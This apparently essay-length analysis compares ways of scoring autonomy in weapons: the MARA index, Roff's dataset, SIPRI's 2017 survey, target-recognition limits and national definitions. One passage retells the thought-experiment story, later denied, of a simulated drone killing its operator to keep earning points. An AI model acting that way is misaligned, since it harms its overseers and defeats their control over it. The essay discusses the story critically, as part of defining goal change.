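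The index is most useful in comparing the Reaper and UCLASS. Their scores differ by 35 points, of which 26 come from the three weighted characteristics and only 3 from the physical characteristics and armament. The scores also give readers a reason to question manufacturers' claims. Guardium's maker advertised it as fully autonomous, but Dickow and colleagues assumed that a person still controlled its weapons and gave it 41.2%. They had no details of Guardium's autonomous functions, so the score is only as reliable as that assumption.

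They also argued that the results supported the 50% threshold, because only weapons that nobody had fielded passed it, which agreed with the common understanding that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But they chose the threshold, so the agreement is weak evidence for it. Their scores for human control are evidence against it. The paper quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which corresponds to a score of 8 or more for human control. Seven of the eleven cases have such a score, including Harpy, Phalanx and the mine, all of which armed forces already had.

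Dickow and colleagues had a narrower kind of weapon in mind, one that roams an open and unpredictable environment for long periods. Sauer drew the same line in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), but admitted that the contrast with older weapons was artificial and passed over a grey area. If the threshold should catch only such weapons, Phalanx belongs below it, since the gun stays on its ship and shoots at incoming missiles, rockets and shells. Harpy is a less clear case because it covers hundreds of kilometres and picks the radar it will hit, but looks for only one kind of target.

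### Changing the weights

Dickow and colleagues suggested that later studies could vary *n* to rebalance the results. They published scores only for *n* = 1, so the other columns below are recalculated from their table. The formula does not permit *n* = 0, but that column shows the effect of the extra weight.

| Weapon | *n* = 0 | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS | 62.1% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
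| Robot insects, swarm | 54.3% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| Robot insect, single | 47.9% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 59.1% |
| Eurofighter | 54.3% | 48.8% | 45.0% | 42.2% |
| CARACaS, swarm | 45.7% | 47.6% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| Harpy | 46.4% | 47.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
| Reaper | 46.4% | 42.4% | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| Phalanx | 34.3% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 37.8% |
| Anti-personnel mine | 21.4% | 24.7% | 27.0% | 28.7% |

At the recommended weight, the Eurofighter, which has a pilot in the cockpit, has a higher risk score than Harpy, a munition that picks its own target. At *n* = 2, Harpy scores higher, with 95 points to the Eurofighter's 90. With no extra weight, the Eurofighter would be over the threshold, the single robot insect would be under it, and Harpy would tie with the remotely piloted Reaper.

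The swarm of boats reaches exactly 50% at *n* = 3, with 115 points out of 230. Harpy never reaches 50%, however much weight autonomy gets. Its three weighted scores add up to 15 out of a possible 30, so each increase of 1 in *n* adds 15 points to both its score and the passing mark, and it always remains five points short.

Several results also depend on single judgments. Recalculating the Reaper's total with human control raised from 2 to 9, and nothing else changed, gives 86 points, or 50.6%. If the operator keeps a veto, human control scores 8 and the total is 49.4%. A real Reaper that chose its own targets would also need better software, which would raise its mission-tasking score, so the example understates the likely change. But it shows that letting the machine carry out every step of the attack, subject to an operator's veto, may not be enough to cross the threshold.

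The Eurofighter scores 1 for human control, which means full and immediate human piloting. Dickow and colleagues remark that most modern weapons should score at least 2 because they contain so many assistance systems, and they describe the Eurofighter's as highly advanced. A score of 2 would bring its total to 85 points, exactly on the threshold. It also scores only 2 for mission tasking, although they say it can prioritise targets, an ability that first appears at 9 on that scale.

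Harpy would reach 85 points if its radio link had no encryption, even though its autonomous functions would be unchanged. The single robot insect is five points above the threshold. An error of one step on each of the three weighted scales moves a total by six points, which could reclassify the Eurofighter, the swarm of boats, Harpy and the single insect. Dickow and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated many of the values, so the 50% threshold cannot reliably separate the weapons near it.

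### Why the landmine comes last

The anti-personnel mine is the only one of the eleven systems with the maximum score for lack of human control. It kills whoever steps on it, and it can stay active for more than ten years. Those two facts give it 30 of its 42 points, because human control counts double. It scores the minimum on almost everything else, since it doesn't travel, has one sensor, can be used only once and has no radio.

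Dickow and colleagues included the mine partly to see whether the formula gave a sensible answer for such a crude device, and they thought it did. They point out that a low score does not make a mine harmless and that international law bans these mines for good reasons. Their defence is partly fair, since they set out to measure military potential as well as autonomy, and the mine has little military reach. But the mine is the only weapon on the list with a treaty against it, and it scores lowest by a wide margin, which is awkward if the score is supposed to help states decide what to regulate.

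Part of the reason is that MARA counts better target discrimination as more risk. A mine that could tell friend from foe would score 4 for mission tasking instead of 1. On a recalculation, its total would rise from 42 to 48, although it would endanger fewer people. One argument for this scoring is that armies are likely to give more freedom to a machine that discriminates well, and a trusted machine can do more damage when it fails. But the laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and improving a weapon's ability to do so would bring it closer to the threshold.

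The communication scores have a similar effect. The Reaper scores 10 for the range of its link because an attacker could interfere with its satellite connection from very far away. The pilot controls the aircraft through the same connection. A weapon with no link is hard to hack, but nobody can recall it.

Removing Harpy's radio would lower its total score, even though no one could then abort the mission. Its score for human control would rise from 9 to 10, which adds 2 points, but its exposure score would fall by much more. The new total depends on how a rater scores a missing link. Dickow and colleagues gave the mine zeros for all three exposure characteristics, although the scales start at 1. They gave Phalanx's wired connection 1 for range, 1 for directionality and 10 for encryption, because it is unencrypted. Harpy without a radio would have 62 points (36.5%) by the first method and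 74 (43.5%) by the second.

Phalanx gets 10 points for lacking encryption on a cable that no outsider can easily reach. Harpy's flight range counts twice, as the distance the platform can travel and as the range of its weapon, because the platform is the weapon. A revised version could correct these scoring decisions. The effects of discrimination and communication are harder to correct because each can make a weapon safer in one way and more dangerous in another, while in a sum the same feature can only either raise or lower the total.

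### The trouble with adding

Adding scores makes sense when a point means the same thing on every scale. Dickow and colleagues describe their scales as cardinal, which would make the step from 2 to 3 equal to the step from 7 to 8. That is hard to defend for human control. At 3, the operator draws a line on a map instead of using a joystick, as at 2. Moving from 7 to 8 lets the machine attack people without waiting for permission, yet both changes add 2 points. The scale is ordinal, like the Air Force's eleven levels.

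The way MARA weighs its scales against each other is even stranger. Each step on the scale for effective shots roughly doubles the number of shots, so a weapon that goes from 4 shots to 16 gains 2 points, as many as it would gain by crossing the line in the American definition. Interaction with the environment has the same weight as human control. The Reaper would gain 4 points if it could plan its own routes and land on an aircraft carrier, the same number a drone would gain if its operator lost the decision to attack and then the veto.

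A group's weight also depends on how many characteristics it has. Dickow and colleagues recognised that a uniform scale from 1 to 10 already gives some groups more weight than others, and they introduced *n* in the hope of making any correction visible in the formula. At the recommended weight, human control still accounts for at most 20 of the 170 points. Exposure to hacking accounts for up to 30, because it has three characteristics and human control has one.

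In extreme cases, points for other characteristics can substitute for autonomy. A weapon with 1 for each of the three weighted characteristics and 10 for everything else would score 116 points, or 68.2%, which is well above the threshold, even though a pilot would control every movement and it would have no ability to navigate or discriminate. A weapon with 10 for each of the three and 1 for everything else would be the most autonomous that the scales can describe, but it would score 71 points, or 41.8%, and fall below the threshold. Nobody could build either weapon as described, since a machine with strategic intelligence would surely have more than one kind of sensor.

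Percentages of the maximum can also be misleading. If a rater follows the scales and gives no zeros, the lowest possible total is 17 points, or 10% of the maximum, so the midpoint of the possible range is 93.5 points, or 55%. The single robot insect scores above 50% of the maximum but below this midpoint.

Even with better scales and weights, a sum would assume that each characteristic adds the same risk regardless of the others. Removing the operator's veto adds 2 points whether the weapon can kill one person or everyone within 100 km. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn et al., 2025) argues more generally that the parts of a weapon often depend on one another in indirect and nonlinear ways. It also argues that whether a system is autonomous does not determine whether it is problematic. For example, path planning is mostly uncontroversial,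 while using facial recognition to find human targets is deeply controversial.

A rough alternative to adding the scores is to multiply each weapon's score for human control by its total for the eleven unweighted characteristics. The Eurofighter then drops to the bottom with 69 (1 × 69), while the Reaper gets 116, the mine 180 and Harpy 450. All seven weapons with 8 or more for human control rank above the other four. I would not make much of this, because the mine scores only 4 points more than the single boat, and multiplying ranks has no better mathematical basis than adding them.

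The weights also need a justification, and more recent indices still lack a firm one. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score for cyber weapons in which a person's ability to override the system has the largest weight, 0.30. The paper bases this priority on the EU's AI Act and Red Cross guidance. It also cites a study in which panels from the military, foreign policy, NGOs and industry consistently chose human oversight as one of the most important values. But that choice does not show how much weight oversight should have, and the paper reports no published study that measured relative weights for its dimensions. It describes its cut-off of 15 as a normative design choice that no court has adopted.

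### The authors' defence and their later work

Dickow and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They called their scores disputable, said that eleven cases were too few for firm conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise. They also wrote that numbers could not replace political will or negotiation. They presented MARA mainly as a framework into which other researchers could enter better data, and suggested that additional formulas might account for the effects of longer range or heavier payloads.

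The researchers' main evidence that the index worked was that its ranking looked plausible. It matched the general impression of how technically sophisticated the weapons were, and each swarm scored higher than a single machine of the same type. But sophistication is not the same as autonomy or danger, and the swarm of boats scored higher partly because the researchers assumed that people would control it less than a single boat. They called the Eurofighter's score "synthetic" because the aircraft has a pilot, and took its high rank as a sign of how much automation crewed aircraft already contain. That is a reasonable reading of the information-processing scores, but it doesn't explain the total very well, since most of the Eurofighter's points come from its speed, range, weapons and radio links.

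The better defence of the index is its transparency. Because every scale and score is published, a critic can find the exact number that produces an odd result and propose another. A government that only announced that Harpy was acceptable and UCLASS was not would give its critics much less to examine. Transparency is a good reason to publish the fourteen scores, but it doesn't require adding them up.

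There is little sign that other researchers took up the invitation to score more weapons. Some of the researchers behind MARA soon tried other approaches. Two months later, *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* (Alwardt and Krüger, 2016) rated weapons on three separate scales without combining the scores into a total. System intelligence runs from 1, for a simple switch, to 7, for a machine that can assess complex situations as well as a human operator. The intended level of human control runs from 1, for full control, to 4, for none. The environment runs from 1, for a fixed position on a battlefield, to 4, for civilian surroundings.

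| Weapon | Environment | Loss of human control | System intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Anti-personnel mine | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phalanx | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cruise missile | 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 3 |

A regulator could then mark a region of this space as problematic. Alwardt and Krüger give the example of an unintelligent weapon that acts by itself in a complex civilian environment. Low intelligence makes such a weapon more worrying, but it lowers the score in MARA. The mine's environment score of 1 is debatable, because a minefield can become farmland again while the mines still work.

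The cruise missile's score for control is also debatable. Alwardt and Krüger count preprogrammed actions as full human control, so a missile flying to fixed coordinates gets the same score as a remotely controlled weapon. The mine gets the opposite score, presumably because its victim determines when it goes off. They present all these values as estimates and doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between automatic and autonomous weapons.

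By 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow, who had helped write MARA, had abandoned degrees of autonomy. In *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* (2019), they focused instead on which functions the machine supports or takes over from a person. They considered it "completely unclear" how to define individual degrees of autonomy or what should follow from them, and urged the German government to define human control instead. A paper from BAKS, the German government's academy for security policy, likewise recommends the functional definition that the United States and the Red Cross use. It accepts that some comparatively old weapons would then count as fully autonomous, even if some people find this counterintuitive. MARA's threshold had avoided that result by leaving Harpy and Phalanx below 50%.

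Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues for a legally binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This duty would not require states to agree on a maximum score. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sauer complained that Germany still had no up-to-date, binding official strategy for using autonomy in weapons, and that waiting for the UN talks to provide a direction had become pointless.

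A functional definition also leaves a grey area, as Dahlmann and Dickow acknowledge. One machine in a network may choose the target and another fire the weapon. Assistance software may filter the data and present a few options to an operator who can't tell how it arrived at them. On MARA's scale for human control, a weapon that such an operator fires could score 7 or less, even though the software did most of the choosing.

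## Two surveys of fielded weapons

Dickow and colleagues scored eleven cases, and none of the three that exceeded their threshold had been fielded. Two later surveys cover hundreds of systems, most of them finished products. Heather Roff, a political scientist at Oxford and Arizona State University, compiled one in 2016. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published the other in November 2017. Both record which abilities each system has, so a reader can check how many weapons would exceed a given threshold, but neither proposes a maximum score of its own.

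Roff began her survey because diplomats had few facts to work with. Conn (2016) reports in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that delegates to the CCW typically referred to only two or three existing weapons, such as Harpy, and that the Red Cross asked for more data on the weapons states already had.

### Roff's coding rules

Roff chose the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France), which made up 74% of the world's arms trade. She used public information to record what the deployed weapons of each country's biggest manufacturers could do. The reported totals differ because she presented results while still collecting data. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a Red Cross meeting of experts in March 2016, contains her summary of more than 230 systems, mostly missiles and bombs. By November the total was 284. *Lethal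 Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), a set of slides, gives 256, which may be an earlier count.

She coded about 20 abilities, nearly all as 1 if the weapon had the ability and 0 if it did not. Control over firing was an exception, scored from 0 to 4. She used yes/no coding to avoid arguing about whether a weapon was "automatic" or "autonomous". A weapon that finds a target, matches it to a stored library and fires gets a 1. So does a close-in gun like Phalanx, which senses incoming missiles, ranks them and shoots without an operator's intervention.

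Roff then combined the main abilities into three indices. Each is a weighted sum, rescaled so that the highest possible score is 1.0.

| Index | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, persisting in an area, navigating, homing |
| Self-direction | Identifying targets, discriminating between target images, ranking targets, acquiring them, and an unexplained entry labelled "Weapon Multi" |
| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting goals or planning, modifying its own goals, learning or adapting |

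Homing was the most common ability in the dataset. The Fiscal Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence Gaining the Upper Hand in the US Military?* quotes Roff's definition, under which a homing weapon directs itself to follow an identified target, whether the weapon or someone else identified it. A pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile at a jet has chosen the target, and the missile only has to keep turning towards it. Roff therefore counts homing as a form of mobility. This seems sensible, because otherwise thousands of ordinary missiles would score as if they chose their targets. But her definition also includes a munition following a target it found itself, so a 1 for homing does not indicate who or what chose the target.

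Homing also does not correct a bad choice of target. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* gives the example of the Buk missile launcher, which is good at finding aircraft but worse at telling a large military transport from an airliner.

### What the indices show

Most "smart" weapons scored high for self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had self-determination. No weapon could set its own goal or mission. Some could change their plans after launch, usually by choosing another route, which is planning rather than setting an objective.

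The abilities appeared in a similar order. Homing, navigation and mobility developed considerably from the 1960s, and target identification, image discrimination and ranking followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Roff attributes this second group partly to better sensors and processors and partly to the wish to fire from further away, since a missile that travels a long distance has to find its target when it arrives. She expected newer systems to receive more and vaguer tasks, which would require more self-determination.

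Conn describes the self-determination index as covering goal-setting, planning and communication, but the slides also include the decision to engage. If all five entries have equal weight (the slides do not give the weights), a gun that fires by itself but has none of the other four abilities scores 0.2, or 0 if its crew switches on a setting that requires approval. Crossing the American threshold for an autonomous weapon therefore changes the index as much as adding a data link that shares information automatically.

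"Few if any" is thus a finding about goals and learning. Roff coded close-in guns as able to attack without a person's approval, so the finding does not mean that such weapons are rare. She was also wary of taking comfort from the fact that people always send the weapon. Nobody expects an aircraft to start a war on its own, and in her view, saying that a human is "in the loop" because a person sent the weapon diverts attention from what happens after launch.

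### "Select" or "detect"

Roff objects to the American definition because the word "select" is unclear. "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked Conn. She suggested at the Red Cross meeting that "detection" might describe existing weapons better, since they can fire only at objects that match a library, and people decide what goes into the library. If a weapon flies to a set of coordinates or follows a laser spot, a person has chosen the target outright. The closest she found to selection was in certain anti-ship missiles, which can identify several ships and pick one. Even these appeared to rank the ships by criteria that someone had set beforehand.

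Suppose the munition over the road has a library with one entry, a particular model of air-defence vehicle. It ignores two lorries and dives on the first vehicle that matches. On a narrow reading of "select", the crew selected that model and the munition only detected an example of it. If two matching vehicles are in view and the munition follows a rule to attack the nearer one, the crew arguably selected that vehicle too, by loading the rule. If selecting requires a choice that no person made in advance, none of the weapons in Roff's summary selects a target, and the American definition covers no existing weapon.

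On the broad reading, the munition selects the vehicle because nobody had decided to attack that particular one. The directive supports this reading, because its "specific target group" does not include every tank of a given model. An operator who has specified only the model has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, so the munition that finds the individual tank must be selecting it. The Red Cross uses "select" even more broadly.

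So the narrow reading is probably wrong as an interpretation of American policy. Roff's coding also fits the broad reading, since she gives a 1 to weapons that find, match and fire. Her objection still has merit because "select" covers acts as different as noticing the only ship in an empty sea and ranking thirty vehicles in a town. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, reports her criticism of both "select" and "engage" but treats the American definition as the natural place to start.

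### SIPRI's map of functions

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) described 381 military systems as of April 2017. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and it was unclear whether the other 11 were armed. The survey included unarmed systems because armies could arm them later. Developers had finished 225 of the systems and were still working on 131, while 11 had been cancelled and the development status of 14 was unknown.

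They concentrated on twelve arms-producing countries, including Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which are not among Roff's five exporters. They left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, mainly because these would have needed a separate study. Roff's sample consists largely of these munitions, so the two surveys overlap less than their similar purposes suggest.

Boulanin and Verbruggen thought it imprecise to call a whole weapon autonomous, so they sorted weapons' automated functions into five areas. A single system can have functions in several areas.

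| Area | Systems | Typical functions in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | Following waypoints, homing, taking off and landing |
| Targeting | 154 | Finding, tracking and ranking targets, sometimes attacking them |
| Intelligence | 56 | Detecting intruders, gunfire or explosives; predicting where a rocket will land |
| Interoperability | 55 | Exchanging sensor data; in trials, moving in formation |
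| Health management | 42 | Recharging, detecting engine failure or a lost data link |

The targeting total needs breaking down, because it includes machines with no weapons.

| Role in targeting | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helps an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Helps an operator; unclear whether it can also attack by itself | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
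| Finds targets but is unarmed, or its armed status is unknown | 24 |

That leaves 130 armed systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 (38%) can attack by themselves. This share matters most to the threshold, but it would rise to 62% if the 31 unclear cases were included. Most of the unclear cases are air-defence systems.

The 49 are mainly defensive weapons that protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. The usual reason for leaving out the operator is that there is too little time to respond. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that an active protection system, which shoots down anti-tank missiles just before they hit a vehicle, can stop a typical missile fired from 400 metres away if it reacts in 300 milliseconds. To stop one fired from 10 metres, it would have to react in half a millisecond, and no person could approve the shot in either time.

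They describe all 17 active protection systems in the dataset as able to complete the whole process alone. Seven were in use, three were in development, six had never found a buyer or user, and one had been retired. If all 17 are among the 49, as the description implies, at least ten of the 49 were not in service.

Roff concluded from her data that armies were developing autonomy to displace people from the battlefield, not to fight alongside them. This seems too general, since SIPRI's dataset contained 50 weapons that help an operator decide and 49 that can attack alone. Roff's sample was likely to produce her result, because missiles are designed to leave their crews behind. But Boulanin and Verbruggen also found that close teamwork between soldiers and robots was still experimental, and that the machines mostly followed a soldier or flew in formation.

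### Automatic target recognition

Automatic target recognition, the software that lets a weapon find a target, dates from the 1970s. Developers store a signature for each type of target, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. In flight, the software searches the sensor's signal for a pattern that stands out from the background and checks whether it matches a stored signature. If several objects match, the software ranks them by preset criteria.

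Some weapons need only a crude test to identify targets. Phalanx's radar determines whether an object is approaching, whether it is on course to reach the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects whose speed falls within a range that the crew can adjust. This works at sea because few harmless objects fly toward a warship at the speed of a missile.

Finding a vehicle on land is harder. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that recognition software did well in good weather against a plain background, but made significantly more false detections in worse weather or cluttered scenes. The munition over the road might recognise a vehicle standing alone on dry tarmac but miss the same vehicle under trees, or mistake farm machinery for it.

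Most systems could recognise only large military objects. Robotic sentry guns were the only type that detected people, mainly by heat and movement, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian. One retired South Korean model, the SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, and Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no other system that could.

A correct match also left much of the legal judgment to the person who launched the weapon. The software in these weapons could not detect whether civilians were standing beside a tank or whether its crew had stopped fighting, so that person had to judge this in advance by choosing a suitable area and time. This is much easier for an empty stretch of ocean than for a road.

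Progress was slow partly because data was scarce. Developers need images of each target from many angles, in different weather and against different backgrounds, and more images to test the result. Armies often keep such images secret, so researchers could not share them freely.

### Machine learning since 2017

Deep learning is an alternative to writing signatures by hand. Developers give a program many labelled images, and it adjusts itself until it can tell the categories apart, building up from simple features such as edges and corners. The roboticist Ludovic Righetti explained in the ICRC report that such a program often gives a probability rather than a definite answer. Someone then has to decide how high the probability must be before the munition dives. Lowering this cut-off reduces missed targets but increases attacks on the wrong objects.

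In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that developers were using machine learning for target recognition only in experiments, and thought it unlikely to appear in deployed weapons soon. The main obstacle was that nobody could reliably predict how a trained program would react to an unfamiliar scene. They cited a test in which researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for a person to notice, and the program labelled the altered picture a library. In another, programs identified objects with over 99% confidence in images that looked like nothing to people.

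Armies began using AI-guided weapons before there was a complete solution. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) says that military and industry groups had already begun to deploy a new generation of them. In 2026, the CSIS paper on drone autonomy described automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. These accounts contradict the 2017 prediction, at least for AI-guided weapons in general.

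It is harder to tell how far the old limits have moved. Widespread use shows that armies find the software worth having, but they may tolerate more misses from a cheap drone than from an expensive missile. The war presumably also eased the shortage of data, since drones film vehicles there every day. Neither the widespread use nor the additional data establishes how often the software picks the wrong object in a cluttered scene, the figure a regulator would most want.

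Some recent changes would not show up in Roff's coding. Software on a drone in Ukraine that takes over the final approach to a vehicle the pilot has already chosen would score 1 for homing, the same as missiles from half a century ago. A program trained to recognise vehicles might or might not score 1 for "learning". Most people would probably say no if its training ended before launch, and yes if it kept learning during the attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen urged diplomats to pay attention to this difference, because a program that changes after testing is much harder to certify.

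### Loitering munitions in the two surveys

Loitering munitions are a good test of the surveys because they can attack and some can choose among targets over a large area. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most were under remote control. Only four operational models could find, track and attack targets by themselves: Harpy, Harop, Harpy NG and Orbiter 1K, all from Israel. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom had started similar projects and cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

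Roff also reported that this kind of weapon was rare. She described loitering with a library of possible targets as a "new frontier" that appeared on few deployed systems but on many in development. Her result does not directly confirm SIPRI's, because the two surveys apparently counted different weapons. By the rule she described, her dataset would not include any of the four Israeli munitions, since Israel was not among her five exporters.

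Three methods give very different assessments of Harpy, all compatible with the same facts about the weapon. In MARA it scored 47.1%, just below the threshold. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it as operating in complete autonomy. A rough application of Roff's indices, again with equal weights, would give it the maximum of 1.0 for self-mobility, because it flies, navigates, loiters and homes, but only 0.2 for self-determination, for its decision to engage.

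The newer Israeli models have two modes. Crews appear to use the fully autonomous mode only against air-defence radars, much as they would use an anti-radiation missile. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, they seem to prefer a mode in which an operator supervises the munition and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this mode human-in-the-loop, but human-on-the-loop fits their description better. Azerbaijan reportedly used Harop in the supervised mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

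SIPRI's decision to exclude guided munitions also affects the comparison. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that loitering weapons are the only offensive type known to acquire and engage targets autonomously. Yet they describe a British missile, the Dual-Mode Brimstone, that was already operational and searches an area assigned by the crew for armoured vehicles, rejecting cars, buses and buildings. They acknowledge that it works very much like a loitering weapon in this respect. The 49 is therefore an incomplete count of weapons that can select and engage targets.

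### Yes/no codes and sales brochures

A yes/no code can be accurate and still reveal little about how an army uses a weapon. DODAAM, a South Korean company, designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to carry out every step of an attack. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added modes in which an operator supervises it or has to enter a password before it can fire. DODAAM said all its current users had chosen the password mode. The gun would get a 1 for engaging by itself, although no known user let it do so. A 0 would also be misleading, because the users could change the setting.

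Yes/no codes also treat very different levels of skill as equal. Mobility has the largest total in SIPRI's dataset, but Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that most "autonomous navigation" consisted of flying between coordinates that a person had entered. A drone that does this and one that plans its own route through jamming would both count as navigating autonomously. The Air Force chart would put them at levels 1 and 4.

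Both surveys depend on what manufacturers and governments disclose. Boulanin and Verbruggen used newspapers, press releases, company websites, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and colour-coded the information by reliability. However, three articles that repeat the same press release are not independent, and the researchers acknowledge that they had trouble verifying many entries.

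Companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to leave things out. Kongsberg, the Norwegian maker of an anti-ship missile that recognises types of ship, said the missile had close to no chance of hitting a civilian vessel by mistake, a claim it had an obvious interest in making. Companies have less reason to advertise software that detects a faulty engine, so Boulanin and Verbruggen suspected that their total of 42 for health management was too low. The criteria weapons use to rank targets are usually secret. A 0 may therefore mean that a weapon lacks an ability or only that nobody has made it public.

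The surveys also share some sources. Roff took her manufacturers from SIPRI's list of the 100 largest arms companies, and Boulanin and Verbruggen used the same list to choose most of their countries. They also relied on her work to describe how target libraries function. Both approaches are likely to miss small firms and new exporters, although Boulanin and Verbruggen noticed that Iran, Poland and Turkey were developing loitering munitions.

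A deeper problem is that both surveys assess one system at a time, so they could describe two machines accurately and still miss what the machines do together. Roff warned that autonomous weapons might first appear as combinations of older machines. For example, a drone could find targets and pass them to a munition that cannot choose its own. Each would count as semi-autonomous, but the commander of the pair might choose only the area and not know which vehicles they would destroy.

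Later work indicates that the 2017 picture is out of date. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that weapons with autonomous functions were operating over larger areas and for longer, and could use more complex or changeable target descriptions. It also found more producers, of more varied kinds. The organisation campaigns for a treaty, but one would expect these trends from Roff's data on weapons in development. The trends also make the commander's advance judgment harder, because a person who launches a munition over a large area for several hours knows less about what it will encounter.

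### Whether there is a natural break

Neither survey reveals a point where automatic weapons end and autonomous ones begin. Roff could not have found one, because she chose her codes to avoid the distinction. Boulanin and Verbruggen examined it and concluded that it was difficult to measure in practice and that experts disagreed about where it lay. Some experts would call even target recognition software automated, since it only compares signals with stored patterns. The history of air defence is little help in locating the boundary, because automatic systems still work on the same principle as the first one, built during the Second World War, although radars and computers have improved enormously.

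The distinction between systems that can attack alone and those that need an operator is more promising, because it depends on a function and not on how sophisticated the software is. It would be fairly clear if inspectors could examine the systems, but SIPRI, working from public sources, could not classify 31 of 130. A crew can also move a weapon with both modes from one category to the other by changing a setting. Even a perfect classification would put Phalanx and Harpy in the same category, so a government that wanted to treat them differently would also need to consider the target, the area and the time. Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore recommended that CCW members stop discussing autonomous weapons as a general category and examine how autonomy in particular functions changes human control.

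The clearest gap in Roff's data is between weapons that pursue a given goal and weapons that set their own. She found many of the first kind and none of the second. A government that placed its threshold there could easily classify existing weapons, but all of them would fall below it, including those that attack without anyone's approval.

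## Definitions that turn on understanding orders and changing goals

China and Britain have both set the threshold for an autonomous weapon near the point where a machine does more than pursue the goal it was given. China's definition required that the weapon learn and develop beyond what people expected of it, and Britain's required that it understand what its commander wants. How demanding these tests are depends partly on what counts as changing a goal, which can mean changing a route, plan, targets or purpose.

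### Route, plan, targets and purpose

A weapon changes its route when it takes a different path to the same target. If the munition over the road meets jamming in the valley, it might approach along the ridge instead. This ability is well established, and Roff found it in some weapons already in service in 2016.

A change of plan keeps the goal but alters the steps, such as which munition attacks which vehicle. The US Air Force demonstrated part of this in December 2020 in its Golden Horde programme. An F-16 released two bombs that exchanged data in flight. Their software detected a jammer, ranked it by rules that people had loaded beforehand, and chose two targets with a higher priority. A software-loading error kept the new aim points from reaching the guidance system, so the bombs hit a preset fallback location. A test with four bombs two months later went better.

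A change of targets alters what the weapon may hit. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British group Article 36, uses the term "target profile" for the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. The munition's target profile might be the shape and heat pattern of one model of missile launcher. If its software detected that a certain type of generator lorry always parks beside these launchers, and began attacking the lorries too, it would have rewritten its own profile. There is no well-documented public case of a fielded weapon doing this in flight. Crews routinely change profiles by loading a new target library before launch, but in that case a person has set the objective.

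A weapon that changed its own purpose would go further. For example, a crew could send a munition to destroy air defences so that friendly aircraft can pass. The munition's software could then infer that the aircraft are not coming and use its remaining battery power to block an enemy supply road instead. Nobody has publicly shown a weapon that does this.

In the best-known story about a military machine turning against its orders, a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites killed its operator, who kept refusing permission to strike. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force officer who worked on testing AI, told the story at a London conference in May 2023. The simulation never happened. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The drone's goal in the story is always to earn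 points for destroying missile sites, and it kills the operator to pursue that goal. A definition that covered only machines that change their goals would therefore exclude it.

Changing the route or plan counts as planning, while changing the targets or purpose counts as objective-setting. The boundary depends heavily on how the crew words the order. Attacking a generator lorry is a change of targets if the order is to destroy launchers, but it may be just a sensible plan if the order is to stop the battery from firing. A machine is less likely to count as departing from a vague order, so a commander could make the same software look more obedient by specifying less.

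### China's five characteristics

China set out its definition in a working paper for the CCW's expert group in April 2018. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, lists the paper's five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- Lethality, which means a payload sufficient to kill.
- Autonomy, defined as "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
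- Impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

Only evolution has much to do with changing goals, and even that is not a close match. A weapon could expand its abilities by learning to recognise tanks in fog, yet still attack only the tanks its crew sent it to find. Another could switch targets by following a fixed program, without learning.

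A weapon appears to need all five to meet the definition. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a summary of a journal article on Chinese policy, calls them "essential features". The table applies them to weapons discussed earlier.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control throughout | Impossible to stop | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes, once armed | Yes, short of clearing it | Yes | No |
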